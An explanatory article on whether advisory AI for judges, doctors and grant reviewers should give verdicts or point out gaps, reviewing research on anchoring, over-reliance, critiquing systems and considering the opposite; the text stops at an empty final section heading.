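# Should advisory AI give verdicts or point out gaps? Evidence from courts, medicine and grant review

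## What is the difference between advice that gives a verdict and advice that points out gaps?

Advisory AI is software that helps people such as judges, doctors and grant reviewers make decisions, but leaves the final decision to them. Such tools date from the 1970s, when programs for diagnosing infections were among the first "expert systems". The usual design has changed little since then, and the software still computes the most likely answer and displays it. In a smaller line of work, the software points out missing documents, objections, or facts that the result depends on, without giving an answer. Experiments comparing the two designs have had mixed results, and much depends on what exactly each kind of advice contains.

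### One appeal, two outputs

In an invented case, a warehouse worker with a joint disease claims a disability benefit. The benefit covers only people who fell ill while insured, and her insurance ran out on 31 July. The benefits office dates her illness to 1 October, the day she first saw a doctor about it, and refuses the claim. She appeals. The judge has her file, which an AI system has also processed.

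One version of the system displays a single line: "72% likely to be dismissed".

Another version gives no forecast. It points out that the family doctor referred the worker to a rheumatologist, but the file contains no letter from one. It also points out that the result would reverse if the illness began three months earlier, on 1 July, when she still had insurance. It then gives the strongest argument for the losing side, here the worker, which is that the doctor's October note mentions swelling since early summer. That would put the onset well before the first visit.

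The single line is a recommendation, meaning AI advice that names an outcome: a diagnosis, a ruling, a score, or a probability of one of these. The 72% therefore counts as a recommendation, even though it comes with no instruction to dismiss. The longer output is gap-finding advice, which names no outcome. The rheumatologist's letter is a missing consideration, meaning a fact, test, rule or argument that bears on the decision but that the file or the decider has left out. The remark about early summer is a counterargument, meaning a reason against the conclusion the decider is leaning towards (assuming this judge leans towards dismissal). The point about 1 July is a sensitivity analysis, which identifies an input that would change the conclusion and how much that input would have to change.

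In practice, advice meant only to point out gaps can also reveal a verdict. A judge who reads that the result "flips" in July can work out what the system computed for October, and the words "the losing side" reveal it directly. A stricter version would state only that an onset up to 31 July meets the insurance condition and a later one does not, or would ask the judge for a provisional view and raise objections to it.

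Gap-finding advice also differs from an explanation of a recommendation, though the two are easy to confuse because they can include the same facts. Suppose the forecasting system says that the case is 72% likely to be dismissed because the earliest medical record falls two months after the insurance ended. This reason concerns the onset date too, but it supports an answer that the system has already given. The note about early summer does not belong in the explanation because it is evidence against dismissal, and a letter that is not in the file cannot be a reason for the forecast.

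Of the kinds of advice that point out gaps, sensitivity analysis is the hardest to distinguish from advice that gives a verdict. It closely resembles the counterfactual explanation used in explainable AI, the field that builds explanations of AI outputs. A counterfactual explanation might say that the forecast would have been different had the illness begun in July. Tim Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, objects that such an explanation lets people ask why another option is not the best answer, but gives them no reasons why that option might be right. He also points out that an explanation accounts for the machine's diagnosis, while evidence for and against a disease accounts for the patient's symptoms, which the doctor was trying to understand.

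### Following wrong advice and ignoring right advice

Over-reliance is following AI advice when it is wrong. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) studied 32 professional pilots who had to divert to another airport in simulated flights. In one scenario, the AI's evaluation ignored heavy traffic at Hanover and wrongly made it look like the best choice. *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (Zhang, 2025) reports that pilots with a system built around recommendations chose Hanover significantly more often than pilots who saw the airport data without AI.

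Under-reliance means failing to follow AI advice when it is right. Suppose the warehouse worker did fall ill in October, so dismissing the appeal is correct. A judge who distrusts software on principle, disregards the forecast and allows the appeal has under-relied on it.

Zhang, drawing on work by Fok and Weld, criticizes these definitions for judging people by how a single case turned out. Someone who follows a system with an excellent record counts as over-relying if it makes one of its rare errors, even though following it was sensible. Similarly, if two loan applicants with identical profiles get the same forecast, and one defaults while the other repays, the forecast is right for only one of them. Fok and Weld prefer to judge reliance by whether the AI was likely to outperform the person on that decision. It is often unclear how to measure this in an experiment, so most researchers,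 including Zhang, still use outcomes.

Advice that points out gaps offers no verdict to follow, but people can still rely on it too much. A judge might adjourn for six weeks to obtain a letter that turns out to be irrelevant, or give weight to a counterargument that is clever but has no substance.

### Tim Miller's case for evaluative AI

Miller proposes evaluative AI, which gives evidence for and against each option without recommending one. He explains it with two imaginary friends who both have a good record on hard decisions. Bluster always tells you what to do, even when unsure, and then tells you why. Prudence asks what you are proposing and gives you the evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you bring up, but never gives you an answer. Miller thinks current decision-support tools are like Bluster. When he surveyed more than 100 people during a talk, only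 three preferred Bluster. The survey is weak evidence of what people would choose at work, and Miller expects users to choose the tool that takes less effort and get worse results.

He argues first that a system that recommends an option also controls which option gets discussed. A doctor who suspects a different disease can learn why the system ranked its answer above hers, but gets no help building or testing the case for her own. Losing that control may matter in itself to someone who has to sign the decision, but it may not make the decision worse, since a doctor in full control can still be wrong.

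Miller also claims that people either ignore recommendations or follow them blindly. Some reject advice from a machine that they would accept from a colleague, while others assume that the machine must be right. He thinks that in both cases they have often fixed on one hypothesis and stopped considering others. Seeing an answer first can also bias later judgment towards it, an effect known as anchoring. Designers hoped that explanations would solve these problems, but Miller cites experiments by Buçinca and colleagues and by Gajos and Mamykina in which explanations failed to reduce over-reliance and sometimes increased it, apparently because participants paid them little attention. He also observed that many expert board-game players with an AI assistant engaged with neither its recommendations nor its explanations.

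Miller acknowledges that explanations did help in some studies, and notes that the experiments showing a lack of engagement used members of the public on low-stakes tasks. Zhang's findings may explain some of the disagreement. In an online experiment, 200 people guessed professions from short biographies with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance on the easy biographies, but became less effective as the decisions got harder and tended to make things worse on the hardest. This is a problem for explainable AI because people most want help with hard decisions.

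The last premise, from psychology and philosophy, is that people faced with something puzzling form a few hypotheses, look for evidence that supports or undermines each, and settle on one. The philosopher Charles Peirce called this process abductive reasoning. Research by Gary Klein and colleagues similarly found that experts use intuition to narrow the field to a few likely options and then test them one at a time. Miller also cites a 2003 study of anaesthesiology residents by Jenny Rudolph. Residents who fixated on a first idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The residents who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. If good decision-makers work this way, a tool should help them test their hypotheses, and a finished answer comes at the wrong point in the process.

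Miller sketches what this would look like for skin lesions. The screen highlights the three most likely of seven possible diagnoses. A doctor who clicks on basal cell carcinoma sees the evidence for it (the lesion's place on the back, its colour, the scarring and the occasional bleeding) and the evidence against it (its asymmetric shape, the itching and a recent change of colour). This partly overlaps with gap-finding advice. The evidence against a diagnosis works as a counterargument, and Miller's research agenda includes letting the doctor change an input and have the system re-evaluate, which is close to a sensitivity analysis. However, the prototype also gives evidence in favour of a diagnosis, and it has no way to point out a test that nobody ordered.

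Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion also requires that people will read the evidence. Miller himself acknowledges a "very real risk" that people who skip explanations might skip evidence too. He replies that people welcome evidence about their own hypothesis more than a defence of somebody else's. This is plausible, but the studies of ignored explanations cannot show it. The first test, reported in *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024), was fairly encouraging. It found higher accuracy when people received evidence than when they received recommendations, along with slightly more under-reliance.

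Miller proposes evaluative AI only for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a human is accountable and there is time to explore. He accepts Bluster when stakes are low, deadlines are tight or decisions are made at scale. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) draws much the same boundary and names medicine, law and critical infrastructure as suitable fields. Zhang would narrow it further, to tasks where the main difficulty is comparing hypotheses. The pilots' main difficulty was instead gathering facts from several sources, and once they had those facts they could readily pick an airport.

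### The critiquing programs of the 1980s

Prudence had a forerunner forty years earlier in ATTENDING, a program that commented on a doctor's own plan for anaesthesia. Perry Miller described it in *Medical Plan-Analysis* (1983) and contrasted it with programs that in effect tried to tell doctors how to do their job. The doctor entered the patient's details, the operation and the proposed plan through menus, and the program assembled a few paragraphs about the plan.

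*Artificial Intelligence Research in Anesthesia and Intensive Care* (Rennels and Miller, 1988) reproduces a passage in which a program comments on a doctor's plan to begin with the drug thiopental for a man with severe asthma and possibly a low blood volume. The program listed two risks: a spasm of the airways because of the asthma, and a fall in blood pressure because of the blood volume. It then described ketamine as an alternative that supports blood pressure and widens the airways, but left the choice to the doctor.

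ATTENDING based its prose on a network of possible anaesthetic plans. Each step carried a list of risks, the doctor's plan formed one path through the network, and the program looked for other paths that might carry fewer risks. So ATTENDING did work out its own alternatives, and nearly all doctors who read the passage would have noticed that ketamine looked like the better choice. Irandoust (2006), in *Critiquing systems for decision support*, calls this comparative critiquing. Analytical critiquing, by contrast, checks a plan against rules and known errors without generating a solution. Irandoust warns that a comparative critic may pull people's work towards the program's own solution, and may flag a plan as faulty when it is merely different. The same warning applies to any modern system that computes a verdict, hides it, and bases its objections on it.

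Gertner (1994), who was designing a critic for trauma care, argues in *Critiquing* that a program should comment on the doctor's plan rather than present its own, because doctors tend to reject software that seems to challenge their judgment and medicine seldom has one correct approach. This argument is largely about what doctors will accept, rather than what makes their decisions more accurate. In the same paper, however, expert judges compared the care patients had actually received in 97 cases with the plans of TraumAID, the program on which the critic was built. They rated the actual care unacceptable in 14 cases and TraumAID's plans in 4, so a patient might have preferred the doctor to get the verdict.

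The approach spread to kitchen design, circuit design and the treatment of high blood pressure. Van der Lei built a program of the last kind for general practitioners, described in *Critiquing Based on Computer-Stored Medical Records* (1991). The approach never became widely used, partly because writing the knowledge down was laborious. *Introducing expert critiquing systems* (Hägglund, 1993) observed that a critic is typically harder to build than an ordinary expert system, because it has to handle many approaches to a problem and not just derive one solution. But a critic can be useful even when it covers only part of a field, as a spelling checker is useful to a novelist.

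### Judges, doctors and grant reviewers

Judges, doctors and grant reviewers mostly meet Tim Miller's conditions. They are responsible for the decision whatever the software displayed, and they have to decide on incomplete evidence. For example, a file may lack the specialist's letter, a patient may not have had the scan, or a proposal may describe experiments that nobody has run.

Medicine, grant review and courts differ in whether anyone ever learns the right answer. Doctors often do, because the biopsy comes back or the patient gets better, although nobody finds out how the same patient would have fared on the other treatment. A grant panel can see how funded projects turn out, but many rejected projects never happen, so it can't learn whether they would have succeeded. A judge may never learn whether a ruling was right. A higher court can overturn the ruling on the worker's benefit, but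 that is a further judgment on much the same evidence, and no later event will reveal the day her illness began.

Without a right answer, it is hard to call anyone over-reliant, because that requires knowing the advice was wrong. The 72% is also harder to interpret. A system trained on past rulings forecasts what tribunals usually do with such files, so if tribunals have wrongly dismissed appeals like this one for years, those errors will raise its forecast of dismissal. The judge can immediately check whether the rheumatologist's letter is missing, but it is harder to tell whether the letter would have changed the outcome.

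## How strongly does an answer seen first pull a person's judgment?

The judge in the disability appeal may see "72% likely to be dismissed" before opening the file. Tim Miller opposes such forecasts partly because, he argues, they anchor the judgment that follows. Most of the evidence for anchoring comes from experiments without AI, and many of those experiments used numbers that people knew were meaningless.

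### The wheel of fortune

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. The participants said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, then gave their own estimate. Those who had spun 10 guessed 25% on average, and those who had spun 65 guessed 45%. The 55-point difference between the wheel's two numbers shifted the average guess by 20 points, or about 36% of that difference.

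Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment. People start from the anchor, move away from it in the right direction, and stop too soon. In one version, they stop at the edge of the range that seems plausible, so someone coming down from an anchor of 65 stops at the top of that range and someone coming up from an anchor of 10 stops at the bottom. Englich (2006), in *Blind or Biased?*, a review of anchoring research in law, objects that this can only explain the effect of anchors that people reject. If the first number already looks acceptable, people have no reason to adjust it.

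Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack proposed the other main account, which is about memory. A judge who wonders whether a sentence should be higher or lower than five years first considers whether five years could be right. That brings to mind facts that would justify five years, such as the defendant's use of force, and those facts are then the easiest to recall when the judge settles on a figure. If so, a high anchor should make incriminating facts come to mind faster. Englich reports a reaction-time experiment in which legal professionals classified incriminating words more quickly after rolling a high sentence with dice than after rolling a low one.

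The two accounts suggest different remedies. If people merely adjust too little, warning them or giving them a reason to be accurate should help, but neither did in the studies Englich cites. If the anchor skews what people recall, it may help more to supply the facts it kept them from recalling. A counterargument does roughly that, and research on "considering the opposite" tests the idea without AI.

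### Dice, prosecutors and damages

In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), Birte Englich, Mussweiler and Strack tested anchoring in sentencing. The participants in the paper's best-known experiment were junior lawyers in Germany with some experience of criminal trials. They read a file about a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time, along with the relevant law. Each then rolled loaded dice that always gave 3 or 9, wrote the result down as the prosecutor's demand in months of probation, and said whether it was too low, too high or just right. They then chose a sentence themselves. The average sentence was about five months after rolling a 3 and eight after a 9. Afterwards, 79% said the number from the dice was irrelevant to their decision.

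Experienced professionals show the effect too. Practising judges and prosecutors with an average of thirteen years in the job showed it even when told that the sentencing demand was random. Englich adds that in several of these experiments the experienced judges were more certain of their sentences, but their certainty was unrelated to how biased they were.

In an earlier experiment, the prosecutor's demand came from a computer science student. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack report in *Anchoring effect* that judges who considered a demand of 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than judges who considered one of 12 months. The difference is again about 36% of the gap between the two demands.

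Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich found anchoring among American judges too. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), they asked federal magistrate judges to set damages for a severely injured man. Some judges first had to rule on a motion to dismiss the case because it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. The motion had no merit, given the injuries, but the judges who ruled on it awarded about $882,000 on average, compared with about $1.25 million among judges who never saw it.

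All of these were paper cases, and most contained a single anchor. Real trials also have an opposing side, but it may not cancel the pull. Englich describes an experiment in which defence lawyers recommended longer sentences after hearing a higher demand from the prosecutor, although none had meant to accommodate the prosecutor. In another experiment, the defence went first with a demand of one month, and the prosecutor's number had no detectable effect. Englich also cites analyses of real court files in which sentences followed prosecutors' demands, but these are weak evidence of anchoring because prosecutors ask for longer sentences in worse cases, and judges would give longer sentences in those cases anyway.

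A meta-analysis of anchoring in law, quoted by Palo Alto University, found a similar pattern in civil and criminal cases, though somewhat weaker in the latter. It also found that a counter-demand from the other side helps somewhat but cannot substantially reduce the effect of the first demand. In the experiments with the wheel, the student and the dice, the answers differed by a third to a half as much as the anchors did. Experiments become famous for striking results, so these shares are probably towards the upper end for sentencing.

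### How far should a person move towards advice?

A roll of the dice deserves no weight in a sentence, but a forecast from an accurate system does deserve some. Moving towards a reliable adviser is therefore not an error, and to call it anchoring one has to know how far the person moved and how far they should have moved. Researchers measure the first of these as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

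Suppose a pathologist thinks 30% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. An AI says 50%, and the pathologist settles on 36%. The weight of advice is (36 − 30) / (50 − 30) = 0.3. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The weight falls below 0 if the person moves away from the advice and exceeds 1 if they move past it. It is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the formula then divides by zero.

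*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people gave an average weight of about 0.3 to advice from humans and a weight of about 0.45 to advice from algorithms. It also cites a weight of 0.54 among general practitioners who used an algorithm to assess cancer risk.

How far someone should move depends on who is more accurate. Suppose that the person and the adviser both err at random around the truth, independently of each other, and that their average squared errors are P and A. If the person gives the advice a weight of w, the average squared error of the final estimate is (1 − w)²P + w²A. This is smallest when w = P / (P + A). With equally good estimates, the best weight is 0.5. If the adviser's typical error is half the person's, A is a quarter of P and the best weight is 0.8. The pathologist who moved by 0.3 would then be using the AI far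 too little. (If both tend to make the same mistakes, combining their estimates gains less.)

So a large weight of advice does not by itself show bias. The dice experiments do show bias, because the number carried no information and should have had no weight. Another sign of bias is that people reach different answers when they see the same information in a different order.

### AI advice as the anchor

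Rosbach and colleagues measured the pull of AI advice on 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The AI was a working model, very accurate on about half of the images and much less accurate on the rest. In a statistical model of all 560 assisted estimates, the expert's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. The AI's weight was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it.

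The advice reduced the experts' mean error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The experts gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own. When it was further away, they still gave it a weight of 0.30, which is a lot for advice that made their estimates worse.

The AI made the experts' estimates more accurate overall but slightly harmed the yes-or-no decision that depended on them. One common DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often an expert switched to the AI's side of that threshold. These switches corrected a wrong answer in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38.

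The weights probably overstate the AI's influence, because no group repeated the task without AI. An expert who looks at an image a second time may correct an earlier mistake without help. When the AI is accurate, that correction also moves the expert's estimate towards the AI's, which would inflate the 0.74 weight in particular.

Seeing an AI's answer may also make people less willing to withhold judgment, as a judge does by adjourning for more evidence or a doctor by ordering another test. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of an animated turtle, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their language model nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment,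 people declined 36% of the time without AI and 6% when they could consult it. In a replication with prerecorded AI answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. The effect was just as strong when the advice appeared automatically.

When nothing was at stake, people with AI answered correctly 9% of the time, compared with 28% for people without it. Confidence, which one experiment measured, rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale. Paying ten cents for a right answer and deducting ten for a wrong one helped a little. When reminded of these stakes at every question, people with AI declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%. People without AI declined 41% of the time under the same stakes.

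Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation because the advice was wrong, but the participants had no way of knowing that. Someone who expects a chatbot to know about films has a reason to answer instead of declining. The experiments did not include a reliable AI, so they do not show whether good advice would have the same effect, or whether that would be a bad thing. The fall in correct answers is harder to excuse, because it means some people dropped answers they would otherwise have got right.

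Experiments on risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, are less consistent. In one, researchers lowered the scores from COMPAS, an American tool, by three points for one group of laypeople and raised them by three for another. The groups rated the same 40 defendants at 3.9 and 6.0 out of 10 on average, so the scores clearly influenced them.

It is less clear that seeing the score first makes this influence stronger. In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, 2021), 531 laypeople estimated the chance that real offenders would be re-arrested within three years. About half saw the score together with the offender's profile. The others gave an estimate, then saw the score and could revise. The first group's estimates were 16.1 points from the score on average, compared with 13.3 points for the group that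 answered first, which is the opposite of what anchoring should produce. Those who answered first moved an average of 37% of the way from their initial estimate to the score (a weight of advice of 0.37). Accuracy was the same in both groups, at just over 57%. However, participants typically spent ten seconds on a case, far less than a judge would spend reading a file.

### Deciding first and seeing the AI afterwards

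If seeing an answer early is the problem, the answer can be shown later. One design makes people commit to their own answer first. Others hide the advice until the user asks for it, or make the user wait while it loads. These designs, called cognitive forcing functions, interrupt the quick, intuitive acceptance of advice.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) found that when the AI was wrong, people who had answered first did better than people who had seen its answer at the start, though neither group avoided over-reliance completely. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance, compared with simply giving people a recommendation and an explanation, when participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish and replace it. It also found a trade-off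 between how well people performed with a system and how much they liked and trusted it. The benefit went disproportionately to people who enjoy effortful thinking, so this kind of design may help least the users who need it most.

Agudo and colleagues' mock trials are closer to a judge's work, and their results are more discouraging. In the first experiment, 150 laypeople in Spain read testimony in three criminal cases, which pointed towards either guilt or innocence. In one case, a fictitious AI's assessment contradicted the testimony. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the assessment, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who judged it afterwards. This gap mainly shows the harm done by wrong advice, rather than a benefit of deciding first, because the people who decided first had not yet seen any advice. Once they had seen it and could confirm or change their judgment,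 only 43% were right, compared with 34% of the other group at the same step, and the difference was not statistically significant.

A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had the same result. After seeing the AI's assessment, 31% of those who had decided first got all three misleading cases right, compared with 30% of the others. In the first experiment, the AI gave a wrong verdict on a case that people could have decided alone. Only 25 of the 150 people accepted it and 58 gave the right answer, but it left the other 67 unsure, and they chose a "medium" probability of guilt.

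Among experts, deciding first can cause the opposite problem. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) gave 19 veterinary radiologists 40 X-rays of dogs and asked which of 33 possible findings each X-ray showed. An AI produced a confidence score for every finding and put a red flag on those above 60%. Eleven of the radiologists saw the AI's output from the start, and eight saw it only after recording their own diagnoses.

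The AI's flags influenced what radiologists reported. Those who saw the flags from the start reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold for a flag and 48% of those just above it, although the AI's confidence in the two sets was nearly the same. For radiologists who decided before seeing the flags, the figures were 25% and 40%. Seeing the flags early made almost no extra difference for findings that needed urgent care, perhaps because the radiologists examined those more carefully.

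Those who decided first hardly used the AI at all. They changed 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, which is about 5% of the cases in which they and the AI disagreed. This would be fine if the AI had been poor, but it was right on 94% of findings, against 91% for the radiologists who saw it from the start and 90% for those who decided first. (The reference standard was the majority view of at least ten other radiologists, who often disagreed among themselves.)

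Fogliato and colleagues also looked separately at the findings on which experts usually agree. When the AI was right about these, radiologists who saw its answer from the start were right 96% of the time, and those who decided first were right 94% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. Deciding first therefore lowered accuracy by two points when the AI was right and raised it by four when the AI was wrong. On these figures, it would improve accuracy overall only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time. The study had so few radiologists that the differences are uncertain and the exact threshold is unreliable. Still, the more often the AI is right, the more accuracy is likely to be lost by making experts decide before they see its answer.

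The radiologists seem to have replaced one anchor with another by sticking to their own first answer. The laypeople who predicted re-arrests did not stick to their first estimates in this way, perhaps because those estimates were percentages. They readily changed a percentage, but Fogliato and colleagues found that they changed their yes-or-no predictions only 10% of the time. Doctors and judges often have to give yes-or-no answers, and they have more reason than an online participant to defend them.

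Pointing out gaps is another way to avoid anchoring the judge early. A note that the rheumatologist's letter is missing suggests no outcome, so the judge can read it before forming a view. A sensitivity analysis is less safe, because if it mentions only 1 July as a possible onset date, that date may become an anchor.

Agudo and colleagues propose that people decide first and then use the AI as a second opinion that warns of possible mistakes. Another person or a committee would examine any disagreement. The radiology study suggests that disagreements should be referred automatically, because radiologists who decided first were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI than those who saw its output from the start.

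## Does making people consider the other side improve judgment without AI?

A list of gaps and objections helps a judge only if considering objections improves people's judgment. Psychologists tested this long before anyone built software to raise objections, and their results range from large improvements to none.

### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, attributed several biases to people's failure to think of possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. They tested a remedy in two experiments with 150 people. One was about how people judge new evidence on a social issue, where each side tends to find fault with the studies it dislikes. The other was about how people test a hunch about someone's personality. Some participants were told to consider the opposite, and others received materials that made the opposite possibility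 more prominent. Both approaches corrected the bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

The instruction to be fair probably fails because people who dismiss an unwelcome study think they are already being fair, so it gives them nothing new to do. Considering the opposite gives them a specific task, such as asking whether they would have found the same method just as flawed if the results had come out the other way. The version with altered materials is the closest to advice that points out gaps, because participants were given the opposing possibility rather than having to think of it themselves. However, there is no reference standard for a disputed social issue, so these experiments could show that people treated evidence more evenly, but not that they reached more correct conclusions.

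### Car experts and an old Opel

In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) tested whether considering the other side reduces anchoring. An experimenter took a ten-year-old Opel Kadett with a small dent to 60 German mechanics and dealers, all with more than five years' experience, and asked whether it was still worth repairing. They could inspect the car. He told half of them that he thought it should sell for about 2,800 marks and the other half about 5,000, and asked whether that was too high or too low.

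Half of the experts then estimated the car's value straight away. The experimenter told the other half that a friend had called his figure too high (or too low, if the figure was 2,800), and asked them for reasons against the figure. They gave these reasons before estimating the value.

| Average estimate, in marks | After hearing 2,800 | After hearing 5,000 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No counterarguments | 2,520 | 3,563 | 1,043 |
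| Counterarguments first | 2,783 | 3,130 | 347 |

The two suggested prices were 2,200 marks apart. They moved the experts' estimates by 47% of that difference without counterarguments and by 16% with them. This is a large effect for one extra question, especially since warnings and prizes for accuracy had failed to reduce anchoring. People can list reasons against a figure without knowing how large their bias is, which they would need to know to subtract it. They do need to know which side to argue, and in this study the experimenter told them.

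It is less clear that the estimates became more accurate. An independent expert had said that a dealer would buy the car for 3,300 marks and sell it for 4,500. Counterarguments brought both groups' averages closer to 3,300, but moved the average of the group that had heard 5,000 further from 4,500. The friend's remark is also a problem, because it gave only the experts in the counterargument group a second opinion on the price.

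Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer also worried that politeness might explain the result. A mechanic may not want to contradict a customer's high valuation, and may feel freer to disagree when asked what is wrong with it. But politeness can't explain why the low figure also had less influence. As a further check, they asked 31 students for the chances that Chancellor Helmut Kohl would win the next German election and that Oskar Lafontaine would be nominated to run. The anchors were 20% and 80%, and the students believed that a random device had picked them. Some students listed three arguments for the outcome, some listed three against it, and some listed none.

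Students who argued for an outcome gave estimates almost one standard deviation higher than students who argued against it. The difference between the two anchors shifted estimates by about two thirds of a standard deviation. The arguments moved estimates whichever anchor a student had seen, even when the argument and the anchor pointed the same way.

Listing arguments moved people toward the side those arguments supported, which corrects their judgment only if they had erred in the other direction. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer accept that considering the opposite may distort a judgment that was accurate to begin with. By the same reasoning, software that always presents arguments against a judge's leaning will weaken correct leanings as well as mistaken ones.

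### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

Organisations often assign someone to object to a plan. A devil's advocate criticises the group's plan without having to offer another. In a related technique, dialectical inquiry, someone builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions and the group debates the two. Researchers usually compared both techniques with an "expert-based" approach, in which the group receives an expert's recommendation without criticism. These older studies therefore compare objections with recommendations fairly directly.

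Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than the expert-based approach, but that dialectical inquiry did not clearly do so. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, summarise past research more favourably, reporting that both techniques improve on the expert-based approach. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, found that groups of middle managers made better strategic decisions with either technique than when they sought consensus. However, the managers were less willing to accept those decisions, which matters when the same people have to carry them out.

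Charlan Nemeth has long argued that someone playing devil's advocate is a poor substitute for someone who really disagrees. In an early study, her participants responded to a devil's advocate mainly by thinking up more support for their original view. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of advocate: one whose real opinion matched the assigned role, one whose real opinion contradicted it, and one whose real opinion nobody knew. Groups with the sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of the advocates. This was true even when the advocate believed the assigned position and the others knew it, which suggests that the role itself weakened the objection.

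Two experiments with three-person groups support Nemeth. In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), 201 employees and managers chose between alternatives and could look for more information. Groups whose members really disagreed at the start were less likely to seek only supportive information, and disagreement prevented this more effectively than a devil's advocate. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009) examined why groups keep putting money into a losing option, and found that a devil's advocate reduced this tendency in groups that already disagreed.

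Roberto (2012) reports a better result for assigned advocates. He and two colleagues asked one member of each group to question assumptions, probe the others' reasoning and encourage them to think differently. These groups performed much better than groups without an advocate. The task was a "hidden profile", in which each member knows something the others don't and the group has to pool what its members know. In such a task, a question can prompt someone to share a fact, whereas Nemeth's groups had to come up with ideas. Roberto adds that in his other research, advocates did better when they got people to explore new options than when they only criticized existing ones.

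A machine instructed to object is much more like an assigned advocate than a sincere dissenter. The difference could matter partly because a sincere objection is itself evidence of a mistake. Suppose a judge is 80% likely to be right, and a colleague objects to 60% of her wrong decisions but only 20% of her right ones. Once the colleague objects, the chance that she is right falls to 57%, because 0.8 × 0.2 / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.57. If a program objects to every decision, the mere fact that it objected is not evidence of a mistake, and she should still think she is 80% likely to be right.

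An objection can still be useful even if the objector doesn't believe it. The judge can check whether the rheumatologist's letter is missing, whoever points it out. A general argument that the illness may have begun earlier is harder to check, so the judge has more reason to care whether anyone believes it. A program that objected only when its own verdict differed from the judge's would provide some of the dissenter's value, but each objection would then reveal that verdict.

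### Competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have tried using a set procedure to make analysts consider objections. Richards Heuer of the CIA designed the analysis of competing hypotheses to stop analysts from settling on a favourite explanation and collecting support for it. The analyst draws a table with the hypotheses as columns and the evidence as rows, then rates how well each item fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). Only the negative ratings count towards the total, and the hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks as the most likely. The analyst later does a simple sensitivity analysis, checking how the conclusion would change if they had misread a few critical items.

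The scoring rule counts only the evidence against a hypothesis. A hypothesis with four items strongly in its favour and one strongly against it scores −2, so it ranks below a rival with almost no support and one mild inconsistency, which scores −1.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, describe a trial that randomly assigned 50 analysts to use the method or to work as they liked. The analysts had to judge which of four tribes a detainee belonged to, knowing the size of each tribe and how common 12 attributes were in it, such as speaking a certain language. Analysts who used the method missed the correct probabilities by 26 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for the others and 33 for random guesses. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but the result does not support the method.

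Analysts who used the method were far better at telling which attributes were informative (their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the true values, compared with 0.17 for the others), but this did not improve their probabilities. Much of the error arose because each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% with the method and 154% without it. Adjusting each analyst's numbers to add up to 100% cut the error by 35%.

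The trial may understate the method's potential, because the two groups worked in similar ways. Most analysts in the trained group counted supporting evidence, against the method's rules, and 80% of the others drew up a table without being asked. The task also supplied all the evidence as percentages, which is rare in intelligence work. But in another test, with 191 law students, those trained in the method rated a suspect's guilt much as the others did, and both groups mostly chose questions that could clear the suspect.

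The bias may also be less common among professionals than Heuer assumed, and making people consider the other side can't do much for those who already do. Of 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets without training in the method, 66% weighed the evidence on both sides, and only 19% relied on supporting evidence alone.

### Premortems, reflection and checklists

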